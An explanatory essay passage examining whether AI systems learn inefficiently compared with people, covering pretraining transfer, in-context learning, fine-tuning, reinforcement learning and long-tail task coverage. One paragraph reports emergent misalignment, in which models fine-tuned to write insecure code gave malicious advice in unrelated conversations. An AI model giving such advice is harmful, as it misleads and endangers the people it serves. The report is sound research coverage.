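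The objection is sound if the aim is to understand human learning. But imagined practice is useful for building an AI system even if it doesn't resemble human learning, because computing is easier to buy than experience. It is still uncertain whether the technique works outside games. Waymo and Tesla already train their cars inside learned simulations of roads, and the cars still need far more practice than the 20 hours a teenager needs, though the small networks in the cars may be part of the reason.

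For office work or scientific research, a world model would have to predict how clients, colleagues or experiments will respond. Some developers use models to imitate customers and other users, but according to Knoche, nobody has shown a world model general enough for everything language models do. When the real environment is a computer program, as in coding, running the program usually takes less compute than predicting the result with a world model, and is more accurate. The companies have concentrated on such tasks, for which data is also easiest to generate.

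### Looking for a different scaling curve

Most of these methods reduce the data needed by some factor without changing how fast loss falls as data grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about computing. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but each further improvement still multiplies the computing needed by as much as before. The essay suggests that a learning system with much better returns may exist, since people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet. Patel likewise concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

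Nobody knows what would put a network on that curve. The evidence so far is against the idea that the brain uses a better learning rule than back-propagation. Researchers have proposed many rules that brain cells could plausibly follow, and Gwern reports that these at best roughly match back-propagation.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes keeping back-propagation but training an extremely large network on a small, varied and carefully filtered data set, with very large training steps. Ordinary training moves gradually towards a nearby solution, which may include much memorised detail. Large steps would throw the network out of such solutions until it landed in one that generalises well. The network would perform poorly for most of its training, memorise little and improve sharply near the end. Gwern thinks this would explain why people learn from less data than networks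 yet remember so few of their early experiences.

The proposal is untested speculation, and Gwern labels it "unlikely". The results on weight decay fit one part of it, since very large networks learned better from limited text when training discouraged memorisation. However, the improvement was only about twofold, with no sudden leap. To test the proposal, Gwern suggests training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, repeatedly raising and lowering the step size, and then trying them on hard arithmetic and on small images altered to deceive a network. If the proposal is right, they should make far fewer mistakes than ordinary networks on both.

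## How a pretrained model learns a new task

Developers usually pretrain a large network once and then teach it one task after another, rather than training a new network from scratch for each task. The amount of pretraining therefore matters less if each later task needs little further training. According to the second half of premise 4, fine-tuning, like greater size, does not fix the defect. Testing this requires measuring how much data a pretrained model needs to learn its next task and how far the new skill extends beyond its training examples.

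### How much task data pretraining replaces

Knoche compared a teenager's driving lessons to fine-tuning after two decades of pretraining. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured a saving of this kind in networks that learned to predict code in the programming language Python. Some of the networks started from random parameters, and others had first trained on English text. For each pretrained network, the team worked out how much more Python a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. This extra amount, $D_T$, followed the formula

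$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters. For the move from English to Python, $k$ was about 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

Suppose a network has 40 million parameters and trains on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. Then

$$D_T=19{,}000\times 300{,}000^{0.18}\times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38}\approx 142\text{ million characters}.$$

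By the formula, pretraining on English was therefore equivalent to training on about 475 times as much Python as the network saw. The measured curve for this network gives a ratio nearer 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single case.

Most of the benefit of pretraining on English text came from the English itself, not from any Python hidden in it. The team tested this by deliberately adding as much Python as could have explained what their larger networks already knew. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the networks' effective knowledge of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times.

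Pretraining helps most when examples are scarce. With ten times as much Python, the ratio in the example falls from 475 to about 72. Pretraining also helps larger networks more. On a small, fixed amount of Python, networks trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept improving.

The pretraining text ran to 24 billion characters, or about 170 characters of English for each character of Python it replaced. That is a lot of text for one task, but the same pretraining can serve thousands of others. Pretraining on text closer to Python worked better. For pretraining text that was half code in other programming languages, the formula gives a ratio of about 1,800.

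Pretraining can also hurt performance. When there was plenty of Python to train on, small pretrained networks ended up worse than those trained from scratch, as if pretraining had made them harder to change. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the term "transfer gap" for the most that pretraining could contribute to a task, even with unlimited pretraining data. If pretraining on English text can contribute little to learning a trade, a company can't make up for missing examples of that trade by adding more web pages.

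### Learning from the prompt

Hernandez and colleagues applied their formula to cases with almost no fine-tuning data. By their estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 would start as if it had trained on 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that amount by 2.8. They call this speculative, since it extrapolates far beyond their data and treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data. But it suggests why a large pretrained model might learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

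A well-known test of in-context learning uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang and had them translate sentences. *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the task, lists the materials as the grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations. A shortened version of the book, including the word list, is about 50,000 tokens long, which an adult could read in an afternoon.

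Tanzer's team scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with a correct one.

| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who learned from the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Pretraining had given the model broad knowledge of languages but almost no Kalamang. It learned the language itself from less text than one person can read in a few days.

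Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the book came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. This weakens the comparison with a student, who can use a stated rule to form sentences unlike any of the examples. Even so, the model learned from few examples.

People and networks may even balance rule-learning and memorisation in similar ways. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained transformer networks and 530 people on the same rule-learning task, then tested whether they could apply the rule to new questions or only recall old ones. Both were more likely to apply the rule after varied examples and to rely on memory after repeated ones. People benefited from seeing varied examples early in training, but the networks did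 not.

In-context learning gives reason to question how critics compare models with people. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a forum thread about Patel's essay, an anonymous commenter objects that Patel compares the wrong things. An educated adult who opens a manual has already learned a great deal, and so has a pretrained model given the manual in its prompt. The commenter says a model can learn a new programming language this way, but concedes that it performs worse as its prompt grows. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, another reply to Patel, accepts his figures but likewise objects that they measure "the wrong loop".

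This is the fairest comparison for an adult learning one more skill, but it is unfair for a child. As Frank (2023) points out, even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas the BabyLM results suggest that a network needs far more text before it can reliably learn in context.

### Learning from worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions with good answers, changes the parameters, so its effects last. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance. They gave it between 50 and 5,000 examples of each task.

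On some tasks, the model's accuracy jumped after fine-tuning on just 50 examples. On others, it hardly improved until the model had seen many more. Accuracy on most tasks levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model needed more examples when the ones it was least certain about pushed its parameters in different directions. This predicted how many examples it would need better than its performance before fine-tuning, which was a poor predictor.

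These numbers are tiny compared with pretraining, but still much larger than a person needs. A clerk learning to sort insurance claims would expect a page of instructions and perhaps a dozen cases. The comparison is inexact because fine-tuning examples often contain only answers, whereas a supervisor can explain why a claim belongs in a particular category.

The skill can also be narrow. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use arithmetic to make 24 from the numbers on four playing cards. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In one test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as stated in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning cut accuracy under the new rule from 11.5 to 3.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0 per cent. The supervised model made much the same mistake as Marcus's networks did with odd numbers, since the value of a king had never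 varied in its training.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models sometimes gave malicious advice in unrelated conversations. This phenomenon is called emergent misalignment.

### Learning from graded attempts

In the earlier example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, three of a model's eight solutions were correct. A common algorithm, GRPO, turns these results into a score for each solution:

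$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. A solution's tokens become more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the score is from zero.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Score of each correct one | Score of each wrong one |
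|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, because no attempt did better than the others. (In practice, the formula adds a tiny number to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts will fail 99.92 per cent of the time.

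Even a successful attempt teaches the model little relative to its length, because a pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that training on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model feedback on every token.

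In an interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that people avoid much of this waste because they can sense how well they are doing before they finish. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He thought that a model with a reliable sense of this kind, which researchers call a value function, would learn faster, but that it could learn the same things without one.

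### Whether practice creates abilities

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do, it can't fix the model's blind spots. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning had so far done no more than that. They compared models before and after the training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

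The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The training had concentrated the model's probability on its most likely solutions, and some rare but correct ones had disappeared.

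A model given many attempts may also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue's team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the original model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by luck. They have weaker evidence that the original models would have produced the same reasoning as the trained ones, because they tested this on only two problems.

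*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 7,500 attempts, so it has only about a 3 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 98 per cent, it will solve the long problem 45 per cent of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

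Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit directly, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. They then added three rounds of teaching. In each round, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could do, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and went back to reinforcement learning. After this, the share was 9.8 points higher than in the original models.

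This supports the finding by Yue's team that a model can acquire new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's solutions. But the teaching covered only 60 problems, and the model learned the rest through its own practice. That so few were enough here is evidence against the claim that every new ability takes a huge number of examples. The result is less helpful to a company whose model is already the best, because it has no stronger model to learn from and may have to pay experts instead.

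*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work in which reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the original model already has a reasonable chance of producing good solutions. It also notes that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. The dispute has narrowed to that question. Longer training may help, as it did in one study that Cai's team cite.

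### How far training on one task carries over

A developer cannot train a model on every problem it will meet, so it matters whether the model can combine familiar skills in new ways. *TimeThink* (2026) tested this with questions about time series, which are successive measurements such as hourly temperatures. The model first learned basic skills from worked examples and then practised with reinforcement learning. On questions that combined skills, practice raised its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.04 for those the worked examples had covered and by 0.18 for those they had not. Its score still rose by 0.09 on kinds of combination it had never practised. Its average on a separate test with real data rose from 0.632 to 0.709.

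*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second could be solved only with the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. Only 0.43 per cent of the attempts examined reached the right final answer after getting the first part wrong, which suggests that the models had learned to carry an intermediate result forward.

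Both studies measure transfer to close relatives of the training tasks. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) studied more distant transfer. They examined more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, and found that most had gained little in other fields. But when the team trained one model on mathematics alone by two methods, reinforcement learning improved its performance in other fields too, whereas supervised fine-tuning often made it worse at general tasks.

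Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about all fine-tuning. Critics are right that supervised fine-tuning often teaches only a narrow skill. Skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer further, at least to related tasks, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores may be a large-scale example. Part of the premise still holds, because the benefit shrinks as new tasks become less like the training tasks, and a model that can't make a start on a task still needs somebody to help it do so.

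### A hundred professors and two students

Patel's remark about the hundred professors concerns models that have already finished pretraining, and so should learn a new skill about as efficiently as an educated adult. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that each skill instead takes at least hundreds of experts to produce examples, marking schemes and explanations. The job advertisements he cites include one for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. If he is right, the inefficiency lies in how models learn and cannot be explained by their starting from scratch.

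Sutskever argues for a similar conclusion. Evolution might explain why people quickly learn to see and move, but their ancestors didn't need mathematics or programming. If people learn those efficiently too, he told Patel, they probably have a better way of learning in general.

The Kalamang results are the best answer to the argument about the hundred professors. Given one book and a few hundred sentences, a model became about as skilled as a person given the same material, in a language it had almost certainly never seen. The fine-tuning experiments also show that a model sometimes needs only 50 examples or 60 worked problems to learn a new task. A company that hires hundreds of experts wants a model that satisfies millions of customers with different documents and standards, which is more than anyone asks of a single trainee.

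But a beginner's translations are much worse than a professional's, and Patel (2025) is mostly concerned with professional work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner where a biologist said that her job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a network to do that. Patel argues that no laboratory would build a training programme for each task like this, especially since the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, whereas a new colleague would learn the task from a few corrections.

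A model might do the same if the biologist put some labelled slides in its prompt, but a prompt can't always convey what an expert knows. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove a version of this in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. If a patient reports pain as 7 out of 10, the true severity could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7 on a finer scale, and no amount of training lets a model recover the exact value from the number alone. A doctor who heard only the number couldn't recover it either. The limit comes from how little information the message carries, and a model that can see images or ask questions has more information to use.

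Sutskever explains a related worry by comparing two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks with public tests in mind. That would explain why a model can excel on a test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

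The comparison is not entirely fair, because anyone who does well after 100 hours must have been more talented or better prepared to begin with. The story therefore does not show that the first student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said that such people have "it", and that he had known one at university, but his answer does not explain the difference.

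The evidence on transfer also suggests that models are not quite like the first student in Sutskever's comparison. Practice in mathematics can help them elsewhere, and GPT-6 Astra has gone from solving contest-style problems to proving results that no one had proved before. But the research agents that kept pursuing weak hypotheses lacked the judgement that Sutskever expects of the second student. His comparison fits tasks like theirs much better than it fits mathematics.

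### What a model keeps

The second student would also keep learning at work. A model that has learned Kalamang from its prompt forgets it when the conversation ends, and needs the book in its prompt again next time. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz quotes Patel's example of writing an essay with a model. Its first suggestions are bad, so Patel rewrites them and tells it what was wrong. After about four paragraphs its suggestions become good, but by the end of the session it has lost what it learned about his style.

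Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by correspondence. A student tries once and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and another student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says nobody will learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes become.

Mowshowitz thinks better notes would solve much of the problem. Patel could save his corrections and put them in every prompt. When a model keeps undoing a useful change to a program, somebody can add a comment to the code explaining why the change is there. A user can try different notes on exactly the same model as often as necessary, which no teacher can do with a pupil. Mowshowitz adds that employers spend years training people, and that few have yet put comparable effort into a model.

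Notes work best for things people can put into words, and a model can read only a limited number of them. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, an employee takes in about 5 million tokens in a working year. A prompt of a million tokens would hold a fifth of that. Most of what an employee hears is not worth keeping, so a good summary might be enough, but writing one requires knowing in advance which details will matter.

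Researchers are trying to make the contents of a prompt last. Cartridges processes a long text once and stores the result in a compact form that the model can load later, so it need not process the text again. *SIEVE* (2026) goes further and trains the information in the text into the model's parameters. One of its tests uses the same Kalamang materials. A company could also fine-tune a model every week on records of its own work. Doing this for every customer would be expensive, and fine-tuning on one customer's work could make the model narrow, like the card-game model.

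*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong post, doubts that a longer prompt could ever replace this kind of training. Its author argues in a comment that a model can use a prompt only to choose among ideas that its training has prepared it to consider, and that some of what people come to understand over years lies far outside that range. If so, a prompt would be enough for Kalamang, which has much in common with other languages, but not for a field that had to develop new concepts. The author accepts that a system that kept retraining itself might learn such a field.

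Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees no difference in kind between such retraining and how people learn. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, but they are improving at both. On many tasks, he adds, models are held back because they are confused or bad at carrying out long plans, rather than because they fail to learn on the job.

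In December 2025, Patel argued that companies' spending on teaching models to use spreadsheets and web browsers is a reason to doubt that AGI is close. If models will soon learn on the job, he wrote, there is little point in paying to teach them these skills beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought models might need another five to ten years to learn as well as people do. The spending is weaker evidence than he suggests, because even an excellent learner is more useful if it already knows how to use a spreadsheet. A better test would be to give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for several months, with the same corrections, and compare how much each improves.

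## Whether broad data can stand in for efficient learning

A slow learner can be good at a job if its developers prepared it for everything the job involves. Premise 5 is that developers can't do this for a general intelligence, because no data set covers everything it must handle. Taken literally, the premise is almost certainly true, but a company can't use it to estimate how much of the work its data set leaves out, or how fast that part shrinks as the data set grows.

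### The coverage argument

The argument for breadth is mostly economic, since developers can train a model on common tasks and spread the cost over every later use. Suppose a company spends $10 million teaching a model to prepare one kind of tax return. If the model prepares ten million of them, the training adds a dollar to the cost of each. An accounting firm has to train every new accountant separately, and each accountant works on one return at a time. Developers can also train a model in far more fields than a person could study in a lifetime.

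Patel accepts most of this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He takes the AI companies' growing revenue as a sign that training models on common tasks is enormously valuable. But revenue is weak evidence of general intelligence, because customers may pay for help with the routine part of a job and do the rest themselves.

Broad data has worked less well in robotics. Patel writes that a person can learn within hours to control a robot arm remotely. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations recorded this way, but their robots still can't carry out complex, open-ended tasks. Broad data has worked best for text and code, where the web supplied a vast number of examples almost for free.

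### Rare tasks never run out

Critics reply that a company will always miss some rare cases, however much data it collects. To see how much this matters, suppose the $k$-th most common task has a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$. The most common task then makes up 61 per cent of all uses, the second 15 per cent, the third 7 per cent and the hundredth about 0.006 per cent. Suppose also that a model fails at a task until it has appeared once in its training data, and always succeeds afterwards.

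If $p_k$ is the frequency of task $k$, the chance that $n$ random training samples all miss it is $(1-p_k)^n$. The share of uses for which the model is unprepared is therefore

$$U(n)=\sum_{k}p_k(1-p_k)^n\approx\frac{0.69}{\sqrt n}.$$

The square root appears because $n$ samples mostly cover the tasks that come up more often than once in $n$ uses. With 10,000 samples, those are the first 78 tasks. The remaining tasks together make up about 0.61/78 of uses, or 0.8 per cent, close to the formula's 0.69 per cent. To cut that share to a tenth, the model must cover about 780 tasks. The 780th comes up only once in a million uses, so cutting failures tenfold takes about a million samples, a hundred times as many.

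Failures also add up over a long job, so a model that handles nearly every single request can still be a poor replacement for an employee. If a project consists of 100 tasks drawn at random, a model trained on 10,000 samples is prepared for the whole project only about half the time, since $0.9931^{100}\approx0.50$. With a million samples, it is prepared 93 per cent of the time.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the general case for a learner that stores every example and can answer only exact repeats. If frequencies fall as $1/k^{1+\alpha}$, failures fall as

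$$n^{-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

If the frequency of the $k$th most common task is proportional to $1/k^3$, cutting failures tenfold takes about 32 times the data. With $1/k^{1.5}$, it takes 1,000 times. The difficulty comes from the long tail of rare tasks. If work consisted only of 1,000 equally common tasks, every additional 2,300 samples would cut failures tenfold. Real language does have a long tail. Hutter found that more than half of the different words in the first 20,469 words of a book appeared only once.

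Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", but he believes it captures a true reason why larger data sets reduce error in the way they do. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a more realistic model, in which a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A piece might be a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. The network learns these pieces roughly in order of how often they help it to predict text. It learns each one suddenly, but there are so many that the average loss falls smoothly.

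They first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to say whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, and the average error fell along the predicted kind of curve.

They then grouped 10,000 correct predictions by a small language model according to how each would have changed its parameters. The size of the $k$th largest group was roughly proportional to $1/k^{1.24}$, which would mean that cutting failures tenfold takes about 150,000 times the data. But they estimate that the exponent could be off by 0.2 or more. An exponent of 1.44 would lower the requirement to about 1,900 times the data, and 1.04 would raise it to $10^{26}$ times. The measurement fits the general theory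 but is too imprecise for planning a training run.

The theory also predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters. Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla law has a parameter exponent of 0.35, which under the theory implies a data exponent of about 0.26, but Epoch's fitted value is 0.37. This may be because larger networks learn more from the same data, an effect that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge their theory leaves out.

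Earlier research had already derived the same formula for people doing debugging, assembly and repair, as Novikov (2026) notes in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and reveals little about the learner. This is a problem for premise 3, because any learner that has to meet each situation before it can handle it will need enormous amounts of data, whether it is a network or a person. To blame the network, a critic has to show that people can handle many situations they have never met, where networks can't.

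### Choosing what to cover

The training samples so far have been random. Developers can do better by choosing them, and Novikov works out the best choice for a learner that needs one example of each situation. In his example, four situations make up 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of uses. Ten random examples leave the learner unprepared for 6.8 per cent of uses. The best mix gives the four situations 33, 29, 24 and 14 per cent of the examples, which reduces that figure to 4.0 per cent. As the number of examples grows, the best mix approaches equal shares. If the developer can collect only five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation.

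A developer who knew the whole list of tasks could collect exactly one example of each, starting with the most common. The table compares this with random sampling.

| Frequency of the $k$-th task | Data needed to cut failures tenfold, random samples | Same, with tasks chosen in order |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1/k^3$ | 32 times | 3 times |
| $1/k^2$ | 100 times | 10 times |
| $1/k^{1.5}$ | 1,000 times | 100 times |
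| $1/k^{1.24}$ | 150,000 times | 15,000 times |

Companies that hire experts in one field after another are trying something like this. The approach helps a lot, but it depends on knowing which tasks exist, as with the easy boards in the 15 puzzle.

Money also limits how far down the list a company will go. Suppose its model handles a billion tasks a year, each success is worth a dollar, and preparing the model for one more kind of task costs $10,000. If frequencies fall as $1/k^2$, the company should stop after about 250 kinds of task, leaving 0.25 per cent of tasks uncovered. If they fall as $1/k^{1.5}$, it should stop after about 1,100, leaving 2.3 per cent uncovered. If they fall as $1/k^{1.24}$, it should stop after about 3,100, leaving 13 per cent uncovered. These prices are invented, but they show how the same company could automate nearly all of one occupation and leave large gaps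 in another.

Some rare tasks also matter more than common ones. Pilots spend very little time dealing with engine failure, but nobody would accept an autopilot that had learned everything except how to handle it.

### What happens to rare things in real models

The best-known evidence that frequency matters comes from image models. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or scene, occurred in large sets of captioned pictures. They counted a picture only if both the caption and an image-tagging program indicated the concept. They then tested ten versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and 24 models that generate pictures from descriptions.

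Performance rose by about the same amount each time a concept's frequency increased tenfold. For example, a model that recognised a bird 40 per cent of the time after 100 pictures and 50 per cent after 1,000 would need 10,000 to reach 60 per cent. The trend persisted when the team removed the 50 million training pictures, out of 200 million, that most resembled the test pictures. The team concluded that much of these models' apparent success on "new" concepts came from those concepts appearing many times in the training data.

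Those models are old and small by today's standards, but later work has found similar patterns at larger scales. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 100 billion pairs of pictures and text. Scores on many common Western-centred tests levelled off, while scores on tests of cultural diversity and less widely used languages kept improving. One would expect this if a model had already learned the common things and more data mainly added rare ones. Wang and colleagues also found that filtering the data for quality, which usually raises scores, can remove some of its cultural diversity.

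Language models show the pattern in their knowledge of facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others had fewer than 50. An automated system checked the nearly 9,000 references the models produced. Among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the number of parameters and the size of a topic's literature together explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

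On a scale from 0 to 1, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher, while having ten times as much literature on a topic raised the score by about 0.08. By that measure, a tenfold larger model could make up for a topic being about 600 times rarer. This is much more than the modest saving that unlimited parameters bring for average loss, perhaps because average loss depends mostly on common text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites similar evidence that larger models answer correctly about rarer facts.

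Models still have trouble with rare facts. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), they often need disproportionately more data to learn these facts, and often generate false answers when they haven't learned the right ones. But facts are the easiest part of the long tail to handle, because a model with a search engine can look them up. A model that hasn't learned to do an unusual job can look up instructions only if somebody has written them, and it must then be able to follow them.

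### Where the calculation misleads

Real tasks overlap, but the calculation treats them as completely separate, as if practice at one never helped with another. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small language models on rare words. Models trained on 100 million words handled the rarest words better than models trained on 10 million, even when the words being compared had occurred equally often in the two training sets. The extra text had taught the models something about language that made each rare example more useful.

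Transfer can be much more powerful when tasks consist of reusable steps. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks that chain together $T$ steps, with $D$ options for each step. With five steps and ten options, there are 100,000 possible tasks. They proved that a suitable learner needs to train on only about $D\ln(100DT)$ randomly chosen tasks, which is 86 in this case. It can then work out nearly any of the others from a limited number of examples. The number is so small because 86 random tasks will almost certainly include every option at every step. (The proof assumes unlimited practice on those 86.)

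The team also tested transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The networks had to work out from examples which two of ten digits determined an answer. Networks that answered directly did little better than guessing on pairs left out of training, however many other pairs they had practised, but those that wrote out the intermediate steps were almost always right. The choice of training tasks also mattered, and if it is bad enough, even practice on nearly all possible tasks may not prepare a network for the rest.

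Other studies found much less transfer. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image networks' accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent on unseen combinations of familiar concepts. More training pictures of the same combinations didn't fix this, but a wider variety of combinations did. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP's success with new combinations of objects depended on how often each object had appeared in its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that its success also depended on how often the two concepts had appeared together, which would suggest that CLIP doesn't fully separate the parts of an image.

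*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how much training data neural networks need to learn to combine several lookups, such as finding a novel's author and then that author's birthplace. On two of the harder tasks, doubling the number of items multiplied the data needed by five or six. Network size made little difference.

The disagreement may be partly due to how the models answered. CLIP and the other image networks answer in a single step, while the transformers that transferred well wrote out their steps, as today's reasoning models do. If so, training data needs to cover the steps that tasks consist of, but not every task. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a simplified case in which a small set of rules generates all the data. Once a network has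 seen enough examples to infer the rules, its error drops sharply.

Premise 5 then depends on whether human work has a manageable number of parts. Preparing an unusual contract may need only familiar steps in a new order, but founding a new branch of mathematics may need concepts that aren't in any training set. Most jobs are much more like preparing the contract, but a general intelligence would also have to do some work like founding the new mathematics, at least if the standard is the best that people can do.

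### Using slow learners to invent a fast one

Broad data might also help indirectly. The laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then use it to solve sample efficiency. Broad data would then have to be enough only for AI research, and the resulting system could learn everything else quickly.

Some of Patel's readers call this circular, since it relies on systems that learn badly to discover how to learn well. But a process can produce an efficient learner without being one. Natural selection produced the human brain, even though it learns nothing during an animal's lifetime and needs enormous numbers of animals. It is more useful to ask how many experiments a slow learner would need to discover a better way to learn.

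Current models are well suited to part of the work, because a program can score each new idea by training a small network on a fixed body of text and measuring its loss. However, results at this scale can mislead, as the early results on cellular automata did. Somebody has to decide which small results deserve an expensive test, and research agents lacked that kind of judgement in the study Buntz described.

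If AI systems did 80 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would still go only five times as fast. Experiments also take time and computing power, however quickly the systems can think of them.

Progress can sustain itself only if each advance multiplies researchers' productivity by more than the work needed for the next advance grows. Suppose the first advance takes six months and each advance doubles productivity. If each advance takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take four and a half months and the third less than three and a half. If each takes three times as much work, the second will take nine months and the third thirteen and a half. Research on sample efficiency could follow either pattern. The evidence on computing is a reason for caution, since each further gain in performance has so far multiplied the computing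 needed.

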